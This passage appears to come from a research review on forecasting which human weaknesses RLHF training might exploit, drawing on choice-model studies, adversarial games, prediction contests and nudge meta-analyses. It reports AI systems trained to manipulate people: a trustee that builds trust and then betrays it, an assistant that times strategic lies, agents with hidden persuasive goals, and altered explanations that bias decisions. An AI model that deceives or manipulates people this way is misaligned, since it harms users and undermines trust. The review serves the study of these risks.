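The second game tests self-control. Players see 350 shapes and must press the space bar for 90% of them, such as orange circles, and hold back for the other 10%, such as blue triangles. The adversary controls only the order of the shapes. It gets no information about how a particular player is doing, so it has to find an order that is hard for people in general.

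Dezfouli and colleagues fitted this network to 770 people and tested the adversary on 139 others. Players made 11.7 errors on average, 23 per cent more than the 9.5 made when the order was random. The increase is modest, but the adversary could change only the order. It moved more of the rare shapes toward the end, where players in the original data were more likely to slip. It did not put them all there, probably because players would then have needed to stay alert for only a short time. The researchers excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, so the result describes fairly attentive players.

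In the third game, which is about trust, an investor receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and sends any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee, choosing to return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. The training data came from 232 people whose trustee had made random repayments. These people generally invested more after a generous repayment.

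Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to maximise its own earnings as the trustee in a trust game, and tested it on 209 people. It repaid a lot at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested only a fifth of their money early on, it returned up to 75 per cent to encourage them. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

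They trained another adversary to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible, and tested it on 155 people. This adversary also needed investors to trust it with enough money. If an investor sends 10 of their 20 units, the trustee receives 30, and returning a third leaves both with 20. If the investor sends fewer than 5, the investor ends the round ahead even when the trustee returns nothing. The adversary therefore repaid generously in the early rounds to raise later investments. The final gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with random repayments.

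Of these experiments, the trust game most closely resembles how an exploit arises in RLHF. The selfish adversary was rewarded only for its earnings, and it learned to build trust and betray it because that was profitable. However, part of this strategy doesn't depend on human weakness, because any selfish trustee would return nothing in the last round, when there are no future investments to protect.

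### When the model of the player is wrong

Dezfouli and colleagues also tested their method on players that follow Q-learning, a textbook model of how people and animals learn from reward. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of what each option pays and usually chooses the option with the higher estimate. After each choice, it updates the estimate for that option:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

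The learning rate α sets how much a single result changes the estimate. If α is 0.2 and the old estimate is 0.5, a reward of 1 raises the estimate to 0.6 and a reward of 0 lowers it to 0.4. The estimate for the other option stays the same, so an unseen reward has no effect.

An adversary trained on this kind of player learned a different strategy. It gave a few early rewards on the target and none on the other square, which was enough to keep the player choosing the target 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Toward the end, it gave the rewards it was required to place on the other square, while rewarding the target more often to cancel their effect.

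The researchers then swapped the two adversaries, and both lost most of their influence. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, had found the same problem in simulations of the same game. They built some reward schedules for a Q-learner and others for a different choice model, CATIE, and tried both on a Q-learner. Some schedules were fixed in advance, and others adapted to the player's choices. The top two rows of the table come from Dezfouli and colleagues and the bottom two from Dan and Loewenstein. Each figure is the share of choices that went to the target, where 50 per cent means no influence.

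| Simulated player | Type of schedule | Built for this player | Built for a different player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network fitted to people | Adaptive | 76.4% | 58.1% |
| Network fitted to Q-learners | Adaptive | 73.8% | 55.2% |
| Q-learner | Adaptive | 70% | 52% |
| Q-learner | Fixed | 64% | 53% |

The adversary built for Q-learners moved the imitation humans 8 points above an even split, while the one built for humans moved them 26 points. A forecaster who relied on the textbook model would have found a plan that pushes people in the right direction, but with less than a third of the available effect. With a bad enough model, a forecaster would do better to use common sense. Dan and Loewenstein tried a simple schedule that puts all the target's rewards at the beginning and all the other option's rewards at the end, and it reached 55 per cent, beating both schedules built for the wrong model.

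All these figures, including the 58.1 per cent, come from simulated players. The swap therefore shows that the fitted network behaves very differently from a Q-learner, but it is evidence about people only to the extent that the network imitates them well. Other research supports the view that basic Q-learning leaves a lot out. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026) reports on 862 people who made more than 600,000 choices among four options with drifting rewards. Recurrent networks, and hybrids of networks and cognitive models, explained variation in those choices that basic reinforcement learning models missed.

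*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) compared a psychological model with a data-driven one on real people. Twenty-five teams of three students answered trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, the players divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted, and the team scored the points given to correct answers. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75 per cent of the time. For the next fifteen, it chose when to lie to do the most damage, taking into account that each visible mistake would reduce the players' trust in it.

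The assistant planned its lies using one of two models of how trust changes. In the psychological model, trust rose with each observed success and fell with each failure, at rates fitted to the players. The data-driven model was a small neural network. The network predicted most accurately how players would divide their points, while the psychological model was less accurate than assuming an equal split. Both attacks harmed the teams, but Musaffar and colleagues concluded that the one planned with the network posed the greater risk.

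This comparison is confounded, because the two attackers also had different reward functions and planned different distances ahead. The algorithm also learned only when to lie, because Musaffar and colleagues wrote the method of lying by hand. Whenever the assistant lied, it agreed with the team's most accurate player so far, provided that player was wrong.

### The Choice Engineering Competition

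Dan and Loewenstein ran their simulations to launch an academic contest, the Choice Engineering Competition. They wanted to know whether quantitative models could influence people more effectively than psychological principles applied by intuition. Researchers submitted schedules for the two-option game, again with 25 rewards on each side. There are about 6 × 10^46 possible fixed schedules, too many to test on people, so entrants had to search for a good one with a model or design one by intuition.

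The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 online participants, each of whom played against a single schedule. They assigned more participants to the schedules that were doing well.

Hebrew University's announcement of the results, *Beyond intuition* (2025), reports that the most effective schedule was built on a quantitative model called CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration), and that it significantly outperformed schedules built on Q-learning or on intuition. CATIE, designed by Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev, roughly simulates a player who remembers how rewarding an option was after similar recent outcomes, follows trends, repeats earlier choices out of habit and sometimes chooses at random. According to *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, mechanisms such as inertia let CATIE explain earlier findings about human choice while assuming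 less working memory.

Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe a different winner, an algorithm called RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick). It led people to choose the target 69.8 per cent of the time and beat every other entry. Its designers did not derive it from a quantitative model. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of them, the idea came from informal tests in which colleagues kept remarking that they had worked out the logic of the game. The designers guessed that people enjoy finding a pattern and will stay with an option to keep the pattern going.

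RaCaS applies this idea by rewarding every second choice of the target for the first eleven rounds. The interval then lengthens in stages to every fifth choice and shortens again toward the end. If the player tries the other option, the pattern stops and resumes only when the player returns to the target. After ten unrewarded choices in a row, the algorithm switches to an easier version of the pattern. It places the other option's rewards in rounds when the player should be waiting for a reward on the target, and leaves any that remain for the final rounds.

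This cost the players money. Those who split their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while the rest found 24.6, a difference worth only about three cents. As a group, the RaCaS players earned no more than they would have by choosing at random.

### Whether the intuitive entry beat the quantitative models

RaCaS beat every entry in the competition, so the university's claim about CATIE can be true only of the fixed schedules. Adaptive schedules have an advantage over fixed ones because they can allocate rewards based on what the player has just done. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, making a schedule adaptive while keeping the same underlying model raised its influence on a Q-learner from 64 to 70 per cent. RaCaS finished about five percentage points ahead of the best fixed schedule, so adaptation alone could account for its lead.

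The two approaches perform similarly when they use the same type of schedule. The RaCaS designers also entered fixed schedules based on intuition. The better one reached about 64 per cent, which *Behind RaCaS* describes as not significantly different from the winning fixed schedule's result. This is hard to reconcile with the university's statement that the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed intuition, unless it beat the intuitive entries as a group and not the best of them. Among adaptive schedules, RaCaS reached 69.8 per cent, and Dezfouli and colleagues reached 70 per cent with a fitted network and no psychological principle. These results come from separate experiments with different participants, so their similarity is only suggestive.

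The RaCaS result doesn't show how much of the influence came from regularity, because the algorithm also hid the other option's rewards, which was the main tactic of the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained. Separating the two effects would require testing a version that hides those rewards but follows an irregular reward schedule. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues propose experiments that vary the degree of regularity, and they acknowledge that predictability, a feeling of control or a dislike of ambiguity may explain the players' preference. They also argue that standard reinforcement learning models cannot explain a preference for structure over expected value. CATIE might partly explain that preference, because a player who remembers what followed similar outcomes would notice a repeating pattern.

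The idea behind RaCaS predicted that people would prefer the regular side, but not by how much. The fitted network predicted 76.4 per cent, and the result was 70. The idea was also one of several that entrants tried, and nobody knew it was the best until the results came in. Developers forecasting a training run from psychological principles would likewise have many plausible principles and no way to rank them.

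### Predicting who is susceptible

The results so far are averages, and people varied a great deal. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues used the two-option game and the go/no-go task again to ask whether they could predict who would be steered. They fitted recurrent networks whose memory held only four numbers, few enough that they could map what each network would do from any starting point.

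The map shows where a player's preference would settle if the same event kept happening. For the two-option game, George and colleagues looked at repeated failures to win. Under ordinary rewards, the preference settled at log-odds of −0.24, or choosing an option about 44 per cent of the time. Under an adversary, it settled at 1.11, or about 75 per cent. They conclude that the adversary changes how players respond to later events, including failures, as well as nudging individual choices.

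A player's settling point at baseline correlated with susceptibility at r = −0.60, which accounts for a little over a third of the variation between people. The 36 per cent of players who resisted the adversary had been close to indifferent between the options at baseline. If susceptibility here means the distance a player moved, the correlation may be partly arithmetic. When everyone ends up at a similar point, those who start lowest move furthest, which would produce a slope of −1, and George and colleagues report a slope of −0.86.

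They suggest using the measure to audit online services. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's log and flag users whose settling point had moved outside the normal range. The same approach could in principle identify raters whose judgement is easy to shift, but nobody has yet shown that susceptibility in a two-button game predicts susceptibility to a persuasive answer.

### Situations missing from the training data

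An adversary succeeds by creating situations that ordinary play seldom produces, and a model fitted to ordinary play is least reliable in those situations. Statisticians call this mismatch covariate shift. Dezfouli and colleagues say it could make their method fail, and they kept their networks small to limit the problem.

Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary scored 73.8 per cent against an imitation of Q-learners and 73.4 per cent against real Q-learners, so the imitation was almost perfect for this purpose. With people, the score fell from 76.4 per cent against the imitation to 70 per cent against real participants, a loss of about a quarter of the predicted influence. The researchers suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those whose data they used to build the imitation. Their method of choosing the adversary may also have contributed. They compared 162 versions and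 kept the one that did best against the imitation, which favours versions that exploit the imitation's errors as well as people's weaknesses.

The researchers propose repeatedly recording how people respond to the adversary, refitting the network to the new data, training a new adversary and testing again. They conjecture that this process will often converge, but they did not try it. An RLHF developer can do something similar by collecting fresh comparisons on the newest version of a model. This improves the forecast for the next round of training, but it does not help anyone make a forecast before training starts.

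An algorithm can find new ways to influence people even when its training data contain no successful examples of them. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied a cooking game in which two players make and deliver soup. They trained an agent on recordings of pairs of people playing, none of which showed one player successfully influencing the other in the way the new tasks required. The agent still learned to steer its human partners toward better play.

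It could do this by combining pieces of different recordings. In an example from Hong and colleagues, one player changes plans and drops a plate on the counter, and in another recording a player picks up a plate because it happens to be close. From the two together, the agent can infer that putting a plate next to its partner will get them to serve the soup. The agent can also aim for lasting effects. If it blocks the way to the onions for long enough, its partner may switch to tomatoes and keep using them after the way is clear.

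A forecaster who listed only the tactics visible in the recordings would have missed these. The recordings contained the information needed to predict them, but in separate pieces that an optimizer had to combine. This is a reason to forecast exploits by running a simulated attack, as Dezfouli and colleagues did, as well as by studying past behaviour. A simulated attack works only for tactics whose parts appear in the data.

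### Steering people through explanations and conversation

Some experiments more closely resemble how people use AI models. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin studied people making decisions with the help of AI recommendations. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. Each recommendation came with an explanation that scored how much each feature of the case, such as age or occupation, had contributed to the recommendation.

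The researchers recorded how between 42 and 80 people per task responded to various explanations. They fitted a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. They then adjusted the scores in the explanation, step by step, until the network predicted the decision they wanted. They never changed the recommendation, and the altered scores still had to support it overall.

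In one experiment, Li and Yin tried to make people's decisions unfair. In the income task, for instance, the altered explanations pushed people toward a high estimate for men and a low one for women. The researchers measured fairness by how much error rates differed between groups. The altered explanations significantly widened the gap in false positives in the income and reoffending tasks, and the gap in false negatives in the text-bias task. The evidence for the toxicity task was weaker. When the researchers used the same technique to encourage correct decisions, accuracy improved in every task except toxicity, where people were already right more than 80 per cent of the time.

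The networks behind these attacks predicted people's decisions correctly only 65 to 79 per cent of the time, yet the least accurate one, for text bias, still produced a clear effect. A rough model of people may therefore be enough to predict the direction of an exploit, even if not its size.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss financial and emotional decisions, such as a purchase or a conflict, with one of three AI agents. One agent served the user's interests, another had a hidden goal of influencing the user, and the third had a hidden goal and a set of established psychological tactics. Both manipulative agents shifted people's decisions and preferences, and the agent without the tactics could be as effective as the one with them.

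This result limits the value of a bias catalogue. The agent didn't need a list of tactics to be persuasive, perhaps because language models have already learned plenty from human writing. A developer can't assume that a model will avoid a tactic that nobody taught it. The result is weaker evidence of which tactics training would strengthen, because the experiment compared agents with different instructions and did not train them on the participants' responses.

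### From simple games to rating answers

The adversaries in the three original games had very few moves. In each round, the adversary chose among four ways of placing rewards in the two-option game, between two shapes in the go/no-go task, and among five repayments in the trust game. An adversary can try each of these moves thousands of times in simulation. A language model chooses among an enormous number of answers, and training mostly strengthens those that its base policy already gives, so it may never discover a weakness that an adversary in a small game would find quickly.

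The researchers also chose the adversary's goal in advance. In the two-option game, they picked the target square, and the adversary's success shows that people can be led to an arbitrary goal. In RLHF, the only goal is approval. The selfish trustee is a better guide to RLHF because it discovered a way of treating people that its designers had not specified.

Nobody in these experiments rated or compared a model's written answers. Li and Yin's participants judged passages written by other people for bias or toxicity, and the researchers manipulated only the explanatory scores shown alongside. Participants also rated the explanations for usefulness, transparency and trust. The altered explanations changed their decisions but received about the same ratings as the ordinary ones. If a developer had used those ratings as the training signal, training would have done little to encourage the harmful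 explanations. A choice model that predicts how to change people's decisions can therefore identify weaknesses that RLHF would not learn to exploit, because exploiting them earns no extra approval.

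## Forecasting contests and meta-analyses: how well choice models and bias catalogues predict new cases

Each adversary in the experiments above exploited a model fitted to the same game it went on to play. A developer forecasting a training run needs a model that generalises to new raters, prompts and answers. Psychologists have tested how well choice models generalise mainly by using gambles, which can be described exactly and which one person can answer by the dozen. The evidence on bias catalogues comes mostly from public policy, where officials have used the catalogued biases to design letters, forms and text messages meant to change behaviour.

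### Prospect theory and a worked gamble

The best-known choice model is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. It scores a gamble by multiplying the value of each outcome by a decision weight and adding the results. Value depends on gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what the person has now:

value of gaining x = x^0.88

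value of losing x = −2.25 × x^0.88

The exponent makes each extra dollar count slightly less than the one before, and the factor of 2.25 expresses loss aversion. The decision weight replaces the probability p:

weight(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, based on the choices of 25 graduate students. With these values, the formula gives rare events too much weight and likely ones too little.

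Suppose a ticket has a 10 per cent chance of winning $100 and otherwise loses $10, for an average gain of $1. Under prospect theory, the win has a value of 57.5 and a weight of 0.186, while the loss has a value of −17.1 and a weight of 0.775. The total is 10.7 − 13.2, or about −2.5, so the theory predicts that people will refuse the ticket. It predicts that they will accept if the prize is above about $127.

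Two entries in a bias catalogue apply here, and they conflict. People overweight rare events, which should make the ticket attractive, and they dislike losses, which should make it unattractive. We can tell which tendency is stronger only from the numbers in the formula.

### The choice prediction competitions

Ido Erev, Ori Plonsky and their colleagues have run open contests to find out which models best predict people's choices between gambles. The organisers publish the choices for some gambles, researchers submit models, and the organisers then reveal the choices for other gambles. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2018 contest, which used 270 problems, including versions of 14 classic anomalies, and kept the results of 60 secret until the deadline. In some problems people did not know the probabilities,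 and in many they chose repeatedly and saw the outcomes.

The organisers scored each of the 20 entries by its equivalent number of observations. This is the number of people a researcher would have to observe before those people's average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model does. The winner, which combined machine learning with a psychological model called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), scored 23.7. A purely psychological entry based on BEAST came second with 22.7, but the difference was not significant. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came sixteenth, with 15.2.

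BEAST starts from the average payoffs and adds a few imagined outcomes. A simulated person considering the ticket above may imagine outcomes at their true frequencies or use one of three distorting tools. The first always yields the worst outcome, the $10 loss. The second treats the two outcomes as equally likely, which makes the ticket seem worth $45 on average. The third registers only whether the ticket wins or loses, ignoring the amounts, and the ticket loses nine times in ten. According to *Beyond analytic bounds* (Agassi and Plonsky, 2024), these tools represent habits that served people well in situations that seem similar.

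Plonsky and colleagues also compared BEAST with prospect theory on 48 gambles without feedback, the kind Kahneman and Tversky designed their theory to explain. BEAST scored 15.2 and the better version of prospect theory scored 7.2. A version of prospect theory with no random error scored about 1, which means it predicted about as well as copying one person's choices would have.

The contest also bears on the choice between bias catalogues and choice models. Plonsky and colleagues distinguish "insights", qualitative tendencies such as loss aversion, from "foresights", the numerical predictions of a model that combines several tendencies. The winning system used both a list of insights and BEAST's foresights, and its accuracy fell when the researchers removed either one. Removing the foresights reduced accuracy even though a machine-learning system given only the insights could in principle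 have learned the sizes of the tendencies from the data.

These results show that a good model can predict choices in new gambles drawn from the same range as the old ones. Agassi and Plonsky looked at gambles outside that range. An earlier comparison of 58 models on 19 datasets had ranked a version of prospect theory first, but it had left out BEAST, which can be fitted only by simulation. With BEAST included, prospect theory remained ahead on handcrafted gambles, but BEAST matched or beat it on randomly selected gambles answered by people whose choices had not been used to fit the models.

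A training run looks more like the random case. Researchers craft gambles to bring out particular effects, and many catalogue entries come from these demonstrations. A model's answers to ordinary prompts are not selected this way, and the forecaster's choice model will not have been fitted to data from future raters. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the contest paper, gives some grounds for optimism. The winning hybrid predicted choices in experimental settings outside its training data, and did so better than carrying results over directly from one setting to another.

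### Thirteen thousand gambles

Until recently, researchers had too little data to learn a choice model from scratch. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) notes that psychologists typically developed their models on hundreds of data points or fewer. Peterson and colleagues changed this in 2021 with *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. Their dataset, Choices13K, covers 13,006 randomly generated pairs of gambles and more than a million decisions by 14,711 online workers.

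*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that a neural network trained on these data captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. The network learned the shape of prospect theory's value function without being given it, and also learned that the value people assign to an option depends on the alternatives. Similarly, in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025), a network trained on 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games predicted people's moves better than the leading theories.

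Even a small neural network can predict people's choices between gambles well. Mullainathan and Rambachan trained one with 2,273 parameters on 8,831 pairs of gambles from Choices13K and tested it on 1,000 others. Its predictions of the share of people choosing an option were typically off by about 12 percentage points (a mean squared error of 0.014). However, the test pairs came from the same random generator as the training pairs, and the same pool of workers answered both sets.

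### Searching automatically for choices that break a theory

Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, used their network to look for weaknesses in expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The theory holds that people assign a fixed utility to each sum of money and choose the option with the highest average utility. It permits any increasing utility function, so most single choices are consistent with it. An anomaly is a small set of choices that no such function can explain. Economists used to construct anomalies by intuition, as Maurice Allais did in 1953 with a pair of choices between lotteries.

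The automatic version is a game between two programs. One, the "falsifier", proposes a few menus of gambles, and the network predicts what people would choose from each. The other program searches for the utility function that best fits those predictions under the theory. The falsifier adjusts the payoffs and probabilities step by step to increase the remaining error. A separate procedure starts from one menu and looks for changes that make no difference under the theory but do alter the network's prediction.

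The researchers first tried the search on a simulated person who follows a version of prospect theory. It found this pair of menus, among others:

| | Option 0 | Option 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Menu A | $6.71 for certain | 87% chance of $8.64, 13% chance of $5.72 |
| Menu B | 89% chance of $6.71, 11% chance of $6.44 | 66% chance of $8.64, 34% chance of $5.72 |

The simulated person picks option 0 from menu A and option 1 from menu B. Both options are worse in menu B, but option 1 worsens more because its chance of a much lower payoff rises more. Anyone with a fixed utility function who preferred option 0 in menu A should therefore still prefer it in menu B. The simulated person switches because losing certainty matters more to them than losing a similar amount of probability in the middle of the range.

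The calculation behind the switch also shows a fault in the simulated person. With the parameters used, the simulated person values option 0 in menu B at $5.67, less than either of its payoffs, because the two decision weights add up to only 0.86. The same fault leads the simulated person to choose some gambles that are worse in every respect. Such choices made up 81 of the 231 anomalies the search found with these parameters, but none of the 51 it found with a slightly different set. Like the adversaries trained on imitation players, this search can exploit a model's defects as well as people's weaknesses.

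Mullainathan and Rambachan then ran the search on the network fitted to real choices. The search produced 881 anomalies for gambles with two payoffs. Of these, 753 were single menus where the network predicted that people would choose a gamble that was outright worse. This may reflect real behaviour, since workers in Choices13K made that choice on 14 per cent of the menus. The other 128 were reversals like the one above. Some generalised effects economists already knew, and others belonged to categories that Mullainathan and Rambachan had not found in the literature.

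The researchers tested the predictions by paying new participants, recruited on a different site, to make the choices in four surveys of about 260 people each. The surveys covered 30 reversals with two payoffs and 30 with three. The share of people whose choices broke the theory was significantly above zero for 26 of the two-payoff reversals and 22 of the three-payoff ones. The average shares by category included 11.4, 8.5 and 7.2 per cent. In comparable paid experiments, about 14 to 16 per cent of people show the Allais paradox.

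A reversal rate above zero is weak evidence, because someone who answered at random would show a given reversal a quarter of the time. Mullainathan and Rambachan estimated how often people would have to pick the wrong option by accident to produce the observed choices. The median rate was between 4.5 and 13.7 per cent, depending on the category, but a few individual reversals required a rate close to 20 per cent. Accidental errors could therefore explain many of the reversals, but they are a less plausible explanation for the strongest ones.

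This search is the closest formal counterpart to an optimizer finding a human weakness. The network corresponds to the reward model, the menus to a language model's answers, and expected utility theory to the standard of quality. The difference that matters for forecasting is that the falsifier is rewarded for increasing the distance between behaviour and the standard, so it searches for errors directly, whereas RLHF reaches an error only where it raises approval. A developer could still use the method on tasks with an answer key, by searching for small edits to a wrong answer that raise its predicted approval above that of the right one. The method doesn't extend to tasks such as writing a letter of condolence, where no theory defines a correct answer.

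### Centaur and its critics

Gambles are very different from written answers. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur, a single model for any experiment that researchers can describe in words. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict only the choices people made in Psych-101, a collection of transcripts covering 60,092 people and 10.7 million choices in 160 experiments.

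The researchers then tested Centaur on data increasingly unlike its training data. The table shows their results, converted to the average probability (a geometric mean) that each model assigned to people's actual responses.

| What was new | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| The cover story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships | 60% | 53% | 54% |
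| The structure, with three options in place of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| The domain, logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available |

Fine-tuning helped in every case. The specialised model barely beat the 33 per cent expected from guessing on the three-option task, so a formula that fits one game closely may be nearly useless for a similar one. Percentages in different rows are not comparable because the tasks offer different numbers of responses.

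Critics argue that Centaur predicts well partly by using patterns in a person's previous choices, such as a habit of repeating or alternating. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions of four experiments with an order to output the letter J every time. A model that followed this order would have predicted people's choices badly, but Centaur still predicted them better than the specialised models in all four experiments. With only the choices as input, it still outperformed those models in two. Its predictions were significantly worse than with the full text, however, so it was also using some of the removed text. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports similar results, and adds that Centaur falls behind on some tasks when the choice history is missing.

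The last finding matters most for forecasting exploits. A developer predicting how a new rater will judge a new answer has no past choices to feed into a model, so one that relies on them will lose much of its advantage.

Oh and Gobet have answered part of the criticism. They trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and deleted different parts of the transcripts across 27 experiments. When they kept the person's choices but replaced the details of the stimuli and outcomes with generic placeholders, the models lost 75.7 per cent of what they had learned and predicted worse than chance. The choices alone therefore cannot explain these models' success.

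In the same study, all fourteen models beat the best language model without fine-tuning when predicting new people in familiar experiments, but only three did so on eighteen new experiments. Oh and Gobet conclude that such models can be trusted for the kinds of experiment in their training data but have not been validated beyond them. A broader test of Centaur itself, in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), was more favourable. On tasks outside its training set, Centaur improved on the base model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

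Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than behaving like them. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur play whole games, feeding its own choices back into the transcript. In one game, the better of two options becomes the worse one halfway through. People switch after several disappointing rounds, but in some runs Centaur never did. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, it made far more errors than people do, and a specialised model predicted people better. Binz and colleagues had found human-like scores when Centaur played a game about exploration. In the same game, Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, the model did not explore more when it had more rounds left.

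Failures over long sequences matter less for predicting a rater, who makes one choice at a time when comparing two answers, than for forecasting how users change over months. Strange inputs are a greater concern, because an optimizer will tend to produce inputs unlike those in the training data. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the Centaur model behaves in wildly implausible ways under simple manipulations and absurd instructions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) develops another criticism, that Centaur models behaviour without explaining the cognition behind it. This is a serious fault in a theory of the mind, but not in a forecast of approval, which only requires predicting behaviour.

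The 2026 study by Binz and colleagues suggests that an ordinary AI assistant, without the fine-tuning, is the wrong kind of model to simulate a rater. Across three model families, the training that turns a base model into an assistant made it worse at predicting human responses in a collection covering 208,021 people. In the Qwen family, this decline grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. The decline was largest for experiments on language and reasoning, the domains closest to judging a written answer.

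### How large are the effects of nudges?

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without changing the options or their prices, for example by enrolling people in a pension plan unless they object. Designers of nudges usually start from a bias catalogue, so their trials show how well the catalogued biases predict behaviour in new settings.

*The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* describes the largest survey of these trials, in which Mertens and colleagues (2022) used more than 440 effect sizes from over 200 studies. The average effect was d = 0.43, meaning that the averages of the groups with and without a nudge differed by 0.43 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the typical person who receives a nudge scores higher than about 67 per cent of those who do not.

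Journals prefer positive results, which inflates any average of published studies. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many disappointing results are missing. After this correction, they found no evidence that nudges work on average. The corrected effect was d = 0.04, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.00 to 0.14, which lowers the figure in the comparison above from 67 to 52. In a separate response, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also rejected the favourable reading of the data.

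The gap between these figures would make a large difference to a forecast of training. Statisticians convert d to log-odds by multiplying it by about 1.81, which gives 0.78 for the original estimate and 0.07 for the corrected one. Suppose, for illustration, that a bias influences raters by one of these amounts, that the base policy shows the corresponding behaviour 20 per cent of the time, and that β is 5. Training would then raise the rate to 93 per cent under the original estimate, but only to 26 per cent under the corrected one.

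Evidence from governments supports the smaller figure. DellaVigna and Linos obtained the full records of two "nudge units", teams that run behavioural trials for public bodies, so selective publication could not distort the results. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 1.4 percentage points in the units' 126 trials, which covered 23 million people, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed the difference mainly to selective publication and small samples in the academic studies.

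The rise of 1.4 percentage points was an 8 per cent increase over the control groups, which implies a change from roughly 17.5 to 18.9 per cent. This is equivalent to a d of about 0.05, very close to Maier and colleagues' estimate from different data. The government trials had large enough samples to show that this small effect was real.

Defenders of nudging reply that an average over such different interventions hides a few large effects. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* sorts the interventions by type and finds d = 0.58 for defaults, with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.00. The largest estimates are the least certain. Making an action more convenient has a d of 1.18, but from three observations and with an interval that includes zero. Changing an option's appearance has a d of 0.81 from two observations, with an interval from −5.84 to 7.47. Some laboratory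 effects are also large. The RaCaS reward schedule described earlier reached 1.16 over a hundred rounds.

The reply is persuasive for defaults, but default effects are probably weak evidence about raters. A default works because doing nothing is easier than acting, whereas a rater has to pick an answer either way. The entries that involve reading and judging have smaller effects and sometimes weaker evidence. Highlighting information has a d of 0.27 in the same analysis. For messages about what other people do, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* found an excess of positive results among the least precise studies, a typical sign of publication bias.

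### Forecasts by experts and by language models

Experts may have knowledge that the catalogue does not contain. DellaVigna and Pope tested this in *What Motivates Effort?* and *Predicting Experimental Results* (both 2018). They paid about 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes under 18 incentive schemes, some monetary and others psychological. After seeing the results of three schemes, 208 academic experts predicted those of the other 15.

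The experts' average forecast correlated with the results at 0.77 and was more accurate than almost every individual expert's forecast. Predictions drawn from published studies of similar schemes did worse than the experts. Many experts also relied on a well-known entry in the bias catalogues, prospect theory's weighting function, and wrongly expected workers to overvalue a small chance of a large bonus.

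Forecasters did less well when they had to rank nudges. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), Milkman and colleagues tested 54 programmes to encourage exercise, which thirty scientists had helped to design, on 61,293 members of a gym chain. Fewer than half of the programmes significantly increased visits, and outside judges failed to predict which would work best. The most effective programme paid a small bonus for coming back after a missed session. In a trial reported in 2022, Milkman and colleagues sent 22 different reminders about flu vaccination to 689,693 pharmacy customers. Neither experts nor laypeople predicted that the best message would be one telling people that a vaccine was waiting for them.

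The two sets of results are compatible. Experts can rank treatments whose effects differ greatly, such as paying people well and paying them nothing. They have to guess when ranking twenty-two polite text messages whose effects differ by about a percentage point, because the order depends on details that no general principle covers. An optimizer choosing among thousands of similar answers also has to rank options that differ only slightly, but it can measure those differences.

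Language models now make such forecasts too. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with 476 measured effects at 0.85, at least as strongly as human forecasters' predictions did. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, so the model had not simply memorised the results. These correlations show that the predictions distinguished stronger treatments from weaker ones, but not that they gave accurate effect sizes, because predictions that were all twice the true size would correlate just as well.

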